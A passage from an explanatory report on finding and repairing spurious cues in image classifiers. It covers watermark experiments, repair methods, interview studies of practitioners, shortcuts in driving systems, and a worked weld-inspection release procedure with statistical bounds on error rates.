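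½ ‖Σ_j α_j d_j − x‖² + λ Σ_j |α_j|.

The first term penalises differences from the original image, and the second keeps most of the weights at zero. A sparse autoencoder works in a similar way, but on a model's activations instead of its input. DictXAI then uses an attribution method such as LRP to calculate how much each pattern contributed to the prediction.

To test the method, Schnake and colleagues added a watermark to every training image of the digit 6. The watermark was a horizontal stripe, a dotted line in varying positions or a small signature in the corner. In the test images, it was equally common on all ten digits. They ranked the patterns by how much their relevance overlapped with the watermark, removed the highest-ranked patterns from the training images and trained new networks.

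In the best results for the stripe, removing 2.8% of the patterns brought the new networks within 0.7 percentage points of the accuracy of networks trained without any watermark. For the dotted line, the new networks matched that accuracy after 5.8% of the patterns were removed, and for the signature, they came within 0.2 points after 1.0% were removed. This is strong evidence that the watermark caused the original errors, because the researchers had planted it and training on the cleaned data restored almost all the lost accuracy.

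The experiment is weaker evidence that engineers could repair an unknown fault this way. The researchers told the program where the watermark was, so they tested removing it but not finding it. They also found the best amount to remove by comparing scores on test images in which the watermark no longer predicted the digit. An engineer dealing with a natural cue might have no such images. Photographs and X-rays are also harder to divide into a small set of patterns than handwritten digits.

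Some of the comparison methods for removing the watermark left grey patches or distorted the whole image. Attribution maps suggested that several of the new networks still relied on the watermark and that some responded to the marks left by its removal. The watermark had appeared only on sixes, so any trace left only on sixes would again predict the label perfectly.

### Side effects

Natural data can also contain a second cue that a network relies on once an engineer removes the first. The black bar in symmetric Camelyon17 appeared only on images of healthy tissue, so a network could still use it to identify healthy tissue easily after a repair had completely removed the colour cast. Delzer and Bender could not measure whether the repaired networks relied on the bar, because they had no labels for it. Their test groups would not reveal this either, because they balanced them only by hospital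 and diagnosis.

Some repairs reduce accuracy where the original model did well. On symmetric Squares, Group DRO correctly classified about half of the minority images that the network had got wrong, but it introduced errors in the majority groups. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC improved accuracy in the minority groups without reducing it in the majority groups.

Accuracy in the worst group can also fall while the average rises or stays the same. On symmetric Smiling, Group DRO raised the average from 51.3% to 56.3%, but accuracy in the worst group fell from 7.3% to 4.8%. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD left the average at 75.4%, but accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers looked at the edited tissue images and could not find the reason. Judging whether such an edit has changed the diagnosis takes a pathologist's knowledge, so this failure is much harder to debug than one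 involving hair colour.

Other repairs were incomplete. The best worst-group accuracy on symmetric Smiling was 51.2%, about chance. The repaired network may still have relied on the watermark, or it may have learned too little about smiles from 800 images. Changing only the watermark's opacity on the same faces would help tell which. If many predictions changed, the network would still be using the watermark. If few changed, the engineer would need better training images of smiles more than another attempt to stop the network using the watermark.

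## How engineers check models in practice, and a procedure for release

Engineers at work often have a good test score, a deadline and no particular reason to suspect a flaw, unlike engineers auditing a model in which a flaw has been planted for them to find. For *Faulty or Ready?* (2023), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners about how they decide whether an image model is ready for release.

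All of them had worked in industry or public organisations for at least three years. Four had built an image model only a few times, and the other 14 had more experience. Each heard the same story, in which an intern had trained a network to recognise rooms, such as kitchens and bedrooms, for an app to help blind people. The participants had to decide whether to release it. The researchers showed them the test accuracy, a table of which rooms the model confused, and some example images with predictions.

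The story contained strong hints of hidden faults. The intern had collected the training images from the web, where rooms look bright and professionally photographed, while the app's users would take pictures in their own homes. The researchers had also chosen images in which certain objects were correlated with certain rooms, such as televisions with living rooms.

Most participants began with the model's visible errors. About three-quarters of the 14 more experienced ones discussed looking for hidden faults only after the interviewer prompted them, and only two participants worried that the users' pictures might be darker or otherwise different. Seventeen of the 18 participants talked about whether the model had learned sensible features, but some considered this much less important than accuracy. One said of attribution maps, "If something hits 99.9% accuracy, I don't look at the saliency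 maps anymore."

A few participants argued that an odd feature isn't a fault if the predictions are right, and that a wrong feature would cause errors on data representative of real use. The argument is sound when such data exist, but Balayn and colleagues point out that contracts or privacy rules can make them impossible to collect.

Only three participants described testing a suspected cause without changing something and retraining the model. One of them would mask parts of an image to see whether the prediction changed. Retraining takes longer and, as the repair experiments showed, its results are harder to interpret. The participants also had no common standard for when to stop. One wanted more than 95% accuracy because the users were blind, others would have compared the model with existing ones or with human disagreement, and some would have left the decision to the client.

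The participants couldn't run a model and had about an hour to talk, so they may have forgotten to mention things they do at work. The researchers also recruited partly through their own contacts. The exact proportions therefore mean little, but it is still significant that so many experienced people overlooked such strong hints.

### Debugging with explanations at hand

In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (2022), an earlier study by the same group, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues gave 18 practitioners a working model and a set of tools. They had trained the model to recognise ten species of bird and planted several faults. Every Gila woodpecker in the training images appeared with a cactus, and no other bird did. Some woodpeckers in the test images had no cactus, so this fault caused visible errors. Hooded mergansers appeared with water in both the training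 and the test images, so the model could use the water to identify them without making errors.

The participants could look at SmoothGrad maps for single images. They could also look at lists of features described in words, such as "cactus", which showed how often the model used each feature and how often its prediction was right when it did. To produce the lists, paid online workers described the highlighted areas of many maps, and a program found which descriptions were associated with each predicted species.

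Two-thirds of the participants identified bugs. They found 3.5 on average and up to seven, though a bug counted fully only if the participant also proposed a sensible correction. Five of them quickly spotted suspicious features, such as the cactus or the water, in the lists. But participants usually examined the model's errors and did not consider faults behind correct predictions unless the researchers prompted them. Some found such a fault by accident when they compared a misclassified bird with correctly classified ones and saw that the maps for the correct ones highlighted the background.

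Others misread the explanations. Some assumed that whatever the map highlighted in a correctly classified image must be a proper feature, but a Clever Hans model can classify images correctly using improper ones. One participant concluded from a few images that the model relied too much on colour, then looked only for more examples that fitted.

The study had no comparison group that worked without explanations, and the researchers discussed four chosen failures with every participant, so it can't show how much the tools helped. It does show that practitioners can find planted cues with such tools and some prompting. The prompting seems to matter, since in the experiment with 200 participants described earlier, only those who had received a warning rejected the flawed classifier.

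### Surveys and accounts from industry

More recent evidence suggests that engineers use explanations for debugging but often don't check them. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with engineers who build news recommendation systems, cites earlier research that found explanations were mainly used for debugging and model development. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Of the respondents, 53% had debugging as a goal and 71% used attribution. Respondents chose a method for its ease of use or documentation (53%) more often than for the rigorous research behind it (29%). About 24% either did not check whether the explanation was faithful to the model or assumed it was, and 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

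Even so, 76% found the explanations moderately or significantly helpful. The researchers warn that people with good experiences may have been more likely to respond. A person who never checks explanations can also find a wrong one helpful.

Research on factory inspection shows the same habit. According to *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), the usual procedure is to train the strongest available classifier, attach an explanation method and display its heatmap, without testing whether the heatmap reflects what the classifier uses. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), on defects in steel surfaces, more carefully describes its heatmaps as visual evidence for operators, not proof that the model is correct.

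Heatmaps can still help operators. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports a randomised experiment in which Siemens factory workers inspected products with the help of a model's quality score. Workers who also saw a heatmap did better. The model alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, so the experiment measured how well people work with a good model, not whether they would notice one relying on a wrong cue.

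#### Two shortcuts in driving systems

First-hand accounts of internal analysis changing a shipped product seem to be rare outside the language-model companies. Two accounts from makers of driving systems come close. In both, the engineers changed the training after finding a shortcut, but they found it mainly from how the car drove and how they had made the images.

*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes a network that steers a car using camera images. Human drivers rarely leave their lane, so the recordings contained few examples of how to return to it. The engineers made such examples by transforming real images to look as if the car had moved sideways or turned. The transformation treated the world as flat, which bent upright objects such as utility poles. The amount of bending depended on how far the engineers had moved the image, so the network could infer the correct steering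 from it.

NVIDIA's simulator used the same transformation to produce its test images, so the network could score well in the simulator by using the distortions and still drive poorly on the road. The engineers then recorded with several cameras at different positions and chose among them at random, so that a given distortion no longer corresponded to one position in the lane. They also changed the training target from the path the human had driven to the centre of the lane. Drivers naturally stray from the centre by about 20 centimetres, which does not distort the image.

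*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem at comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance systems. The company's simulator also moved real images to new viewpoints, and the driving network used the resulting artefacts to predict its next action. The researchers propose a second simulator, a network that generates the images itself, and they deployed a driving network trained in it. The new simulator also has inaccuracies. When the researchers told it to move the car half a metre sideways, it moved the car less than that.

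#### Checks on the data alone

Engineers can find some serious faults without examining the model. *DeepFix* (Seydou and Sharma, 2026) describes a tool that runs up to 80 automatic checks on a dataset and a model and uses language models to interpret the results. In a consulting project on measuring food waste from photographs, the tool found that 75% of the labels in the test set did not occur in the training set. The colours of the two sets also differed greatly, which suggested inconsistent photography. The difference in blue intensity was 0.96 on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. This is the toolmakers' own account of one project for an unnamed company, but the checks are easy to run and the faults would have made any test score meaningless.

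Time is another obstacle. In Help Net Security's *AI got it wrong with high confidence. Now what?*, Christian Debes, who leads data analytics at the consultancy SPRYFOX, says that most teams log a high-confidence error, perhaps add it to a test set, and move on. In his experience, many organisations budget for new features but not for finding out why a model fails. This is one consultant's opinion, though it fits the interview findings.

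### A release procedure

The next table gives a procedure that addresses these gaps, with the basis for each step. None of the studies tested the whole sequence, so the order is also a matter of judgement.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. List plausible cues with a domain expert | Mostly judgement; participants in the bird study used expert information to form and check hypotheses |
| 2. Search for cues that nobody listed | Evidence that searches find real faults, but not that they find all of them |
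| 3. State each cue as a hypothesis with a predicted result | Judgement, prompted by the errors that practitioners made without one |
| 4. Test the hypothesis by intervention | Strong evidence |
| 5. Collect minority-group examples | Strong evidence |
| 6. Repair the model | Evidence that repairs can work; the choice of repair is largely judgement |
| 7. Retest on data from a new site | Strong evidence |
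| 8. Apply a release criterion set in advance | Statistics for the number of examples; judgement for the threshold |
| 9. Monitor after release and recheck after changes | Evidence that changes cause failures; judgement for how often to check |

#### Finding the cue in a weld-inspection model

Suppose a factory wants a model that sorts photographs of welds into sound and defective. It has 10,000 labelled images and holds back 2,000 of them for testing. The model gets 95% of these right. Nobody has recorded which images show glare from a lamp, but if someone had, the results would look like this:

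| Group | Test images | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Defective, glare | 360 | 5 |
| Defective, no glare | 40 | 20 |
| Sound, glare | 80 | 56 |
| Sound, no glare | 1,520 | 19 |
| All | 2,000 | 100 |

The engineer starts by asking a welding inspector what else, besides the defects, might differ between images of defective and sound welds. The inspector mentions chalk marks, the type of joint and glare. When inspectors suspect a defect, they hold a lamp over the weld and photograph it again, so nine in ten images of defective welds show glare. On the production line, a fixed camera will photograph every weld under soft light, so the model won't have glare as a cue when it needs to detect a defect.

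Next, the engineer searches for cues that aren't on the list by comparing simple properties such as brightness between the classes, clustering the attribution maps and looking through the groups of errors. In one cluster, the maps highlight a clamp that holds parts at the repair bench, a cue the inspector hadn't thought of. The engineer examines the largest cluster as well as the outliers.

For each cue, the engineer then writes down what should happen if the model uses it. For glare, the engineer predicts that adding it to images of sound welds will change many answers to "defective", and that adding a dull patch of the same size will not. Recording the prediction before the test makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result or to settle for a few images that fit.

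The engineer takes 200 images of sound, glare-free welds that the model classified correctly and adds glare to them. The prediction changes for 140 of them, or 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 76%. Adding the dull patch instead changes only six predictions, and adding the clamp changes five. Because the clamp changes no more predictions than the dull patch, the engineer gives the clamp a lower priority.

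This test shows that glare causes false alarms. The greater danger on the production line is that the model will miss defects when there is no glare. To measure that, the engineer takes 100 rejected parts from the repair bench and photographs each one twice, with the lamp on and off. The model recognises 98 of the defects with the lamp on and 52 with it off. Because only the lamp changed, these photographs are better evidence than edited images.

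#### How many examples a claim needs

The engineer repairs the model and wants to know whether it still misses defects that appear without glare. The test set has only 40 images of such defects. If the engineer uses half of them to choose between repairs, 20 remain for the final test. Suppose the repaired model makes no errors on those 20.

If the model's true error rate in this group is *e*, the chance of getting *n* independent images right in a row is (1 − *e*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

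upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model makes no errors on 20 images, the upper bound on its error rate is about 14%, so the perfect result is compatible with a model that misses one defect in seven. With no errors on 300 images, the bound is about 1%. For larger samples, it is roughly 3 divided by *n*, the number of images.

A claim needs more images if the model makes any errors. The table shows how many it takes to support a given upper bound.

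| Upper bound on error rate | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

These numbers assume that the images are independent and resemble those the model will be used on. Three hundred photographs of 20 welds don't count as 300 independent examples. The engineer also can't reuse images that were used to train or choose the repaired model.

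The effort needed to collect the examples depends on the cue. If 2% of welds are defective, the factory would have to inspect about 15,000 new welds to find 300 defects. Photographing 300 rejected parts again with the lamp off is much faster. A hospital usually can't retake a patient's X-ray just to change the cue, so it may have to wait for suitable cases or get them from elsewhere.

#### Repair, retest and release

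The engineer photographs 700 rejected parts without the lamp and uses 300 of the images for repair, 100 to choose between repaired models and 300 for the final test. Retraining only the last layer is a sensible first attempt because it is quick. If it fails, the engineer can try one of the more extensive repairs. It works in this example. Adding glare to the 200 sound welds now changes seven predictions, about as many as the dull patch did.

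The factory sets its criterion before looking at the final results. The upper bound on the miss rate without glare must be below 3%, and added glare may change at most 10 of the 200 predictions. With 300 images, the first condition allows at most three misses. The model misses one defect in the factory's own test, which gives an upper bound of about 1.6%. On 300 defective welds from a second factory with different cameras, it misses three, which gives an upper bound of about 2.6%.

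The second factory's results are useful only if someone has recorded the lighting. If inspectors there also hold lamps over suspicious welds, a model that relies on glare could do well there too, much as a pneumothorax model that relies on chest drains can do well at any hospital.

Whether 3% is low enough depends on what happens if a weld breaks and on whether another inspection follows, so the factory can't decide this from statistics alone. A factory that makes garden furniture could accept a model that would be unacceptable for pressure vessels. If the model fails the criterion, the factory can still use it in a limited way, for example to decide which welds a person inspects first.

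#### After release

Missed defects are hard to notice in production. If 2% of welds are defective and the model misses 2% of those, only about 4 in 10,000 welds have a defect that it misses. Inspecting a few hundred of the welds it passed would probably reveal none. The factory will learn more by regularly sending parts with known defects down the line. It should also track the share of images with glare and the share of welds the model rejects, because a sudden change in either suggests conditions have changed.

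The engineer should keep the test images and repeat the interventions whenever the factory changes its lamps, cameras, image-processing software or the general model the classifier is built on. Even an apparent improvement can expose an old fault, as when the defect detectors lost accuracy after a switch to a better resizing routine.

Internal monitors also need rechecking. Developers of language models now use probes in production to detect misuse. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested 768 probes and found that those reading the model's representation of a prompt kept working when the batch size or numerical precision changed. A change in the kind of input is a greater problem. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes struggle with very long texts and multi-turn conversations.

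### Cost and access

The weld tests need little computing. Running a few hundred edited images through a classifier takes minutes, while retraining a large model for every suspected cause can take days. Probes also need little computing, because they reuse activations the model already computes. People's time costs more. Someone has to label cues, judge clusters and photograph parts again, and the bird study had to pay workers to describe the maps for its word lists. Balayn and colleagues warn that this can become expensive with many images or classes. A team with little time should probably cut some of the search before the intervention or the minority-group test, since those two measure the risk directly. That order is a judgement, and it makes the team more likely to miss cues that nobody listed.

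Much of the procedure works without access to the model's internals. A factory that buys its model from a vendor and sees only the predictions can still list cues, add glare, switch the lamp off, collect minority examples and set a criterion. It can also search for groups of errors using another model's representation of the images. It would have to ask the vendor to run probes, compute gradient-based attribution maps or retrain the last layer.

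Debes says in the Help Net Security interview that buyers often rely on a vendor's assurances because they lack the expertise to evaluate the system. The lamp test doesn't require that expertise, and the factory could make passing it a condition of purchase. Without internal access, however, the factory could learn little from a failed test about whether the model never learned to recognise defects or learned to but gave them too little weight.

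### Who decides that a cue is spurious

An intervention can show that the model uses glare, but someone still has to decide whether it should. Light reflected from a weld can be real evidence of a defect, because a crack or pore interrupts the reflection. But inspectors use the hand lamp only after they suspect a defect, so a model that relies on the lamp's glare is partly copying their earlier judgement.

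Reaching this conclusion took both the welding inspector, who knows what a defect looks like, and the engineer, who knows how the images entered the dataset. For everyday subjects, the engineer may know enough. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) reports six sessions in which computer science students marked a model's concepts as spurious. Some of this work used the Waterbirds images, where most people can tell a bird from its background. The same students would have had much more trouble with welds or tissue samples. The practitioners in the bird study found lists of features hard to interpret because none of them was an expert on birds.

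People can also disagree for good reasons. A production manager may want to keep a cue that improves accuracy in this factory, while a safety officer objects that it will disappear when the lighting changes. The person who answers for missed defects should make the final decision after hearing from the inspector and the engineer. It helps to record the reason as well as the decision. If the factory later fits the same lamp above every weld on the line, glare will no longer reveal which welds an inspector suspected. An engineer who reads the record will then know which assumption to test again.
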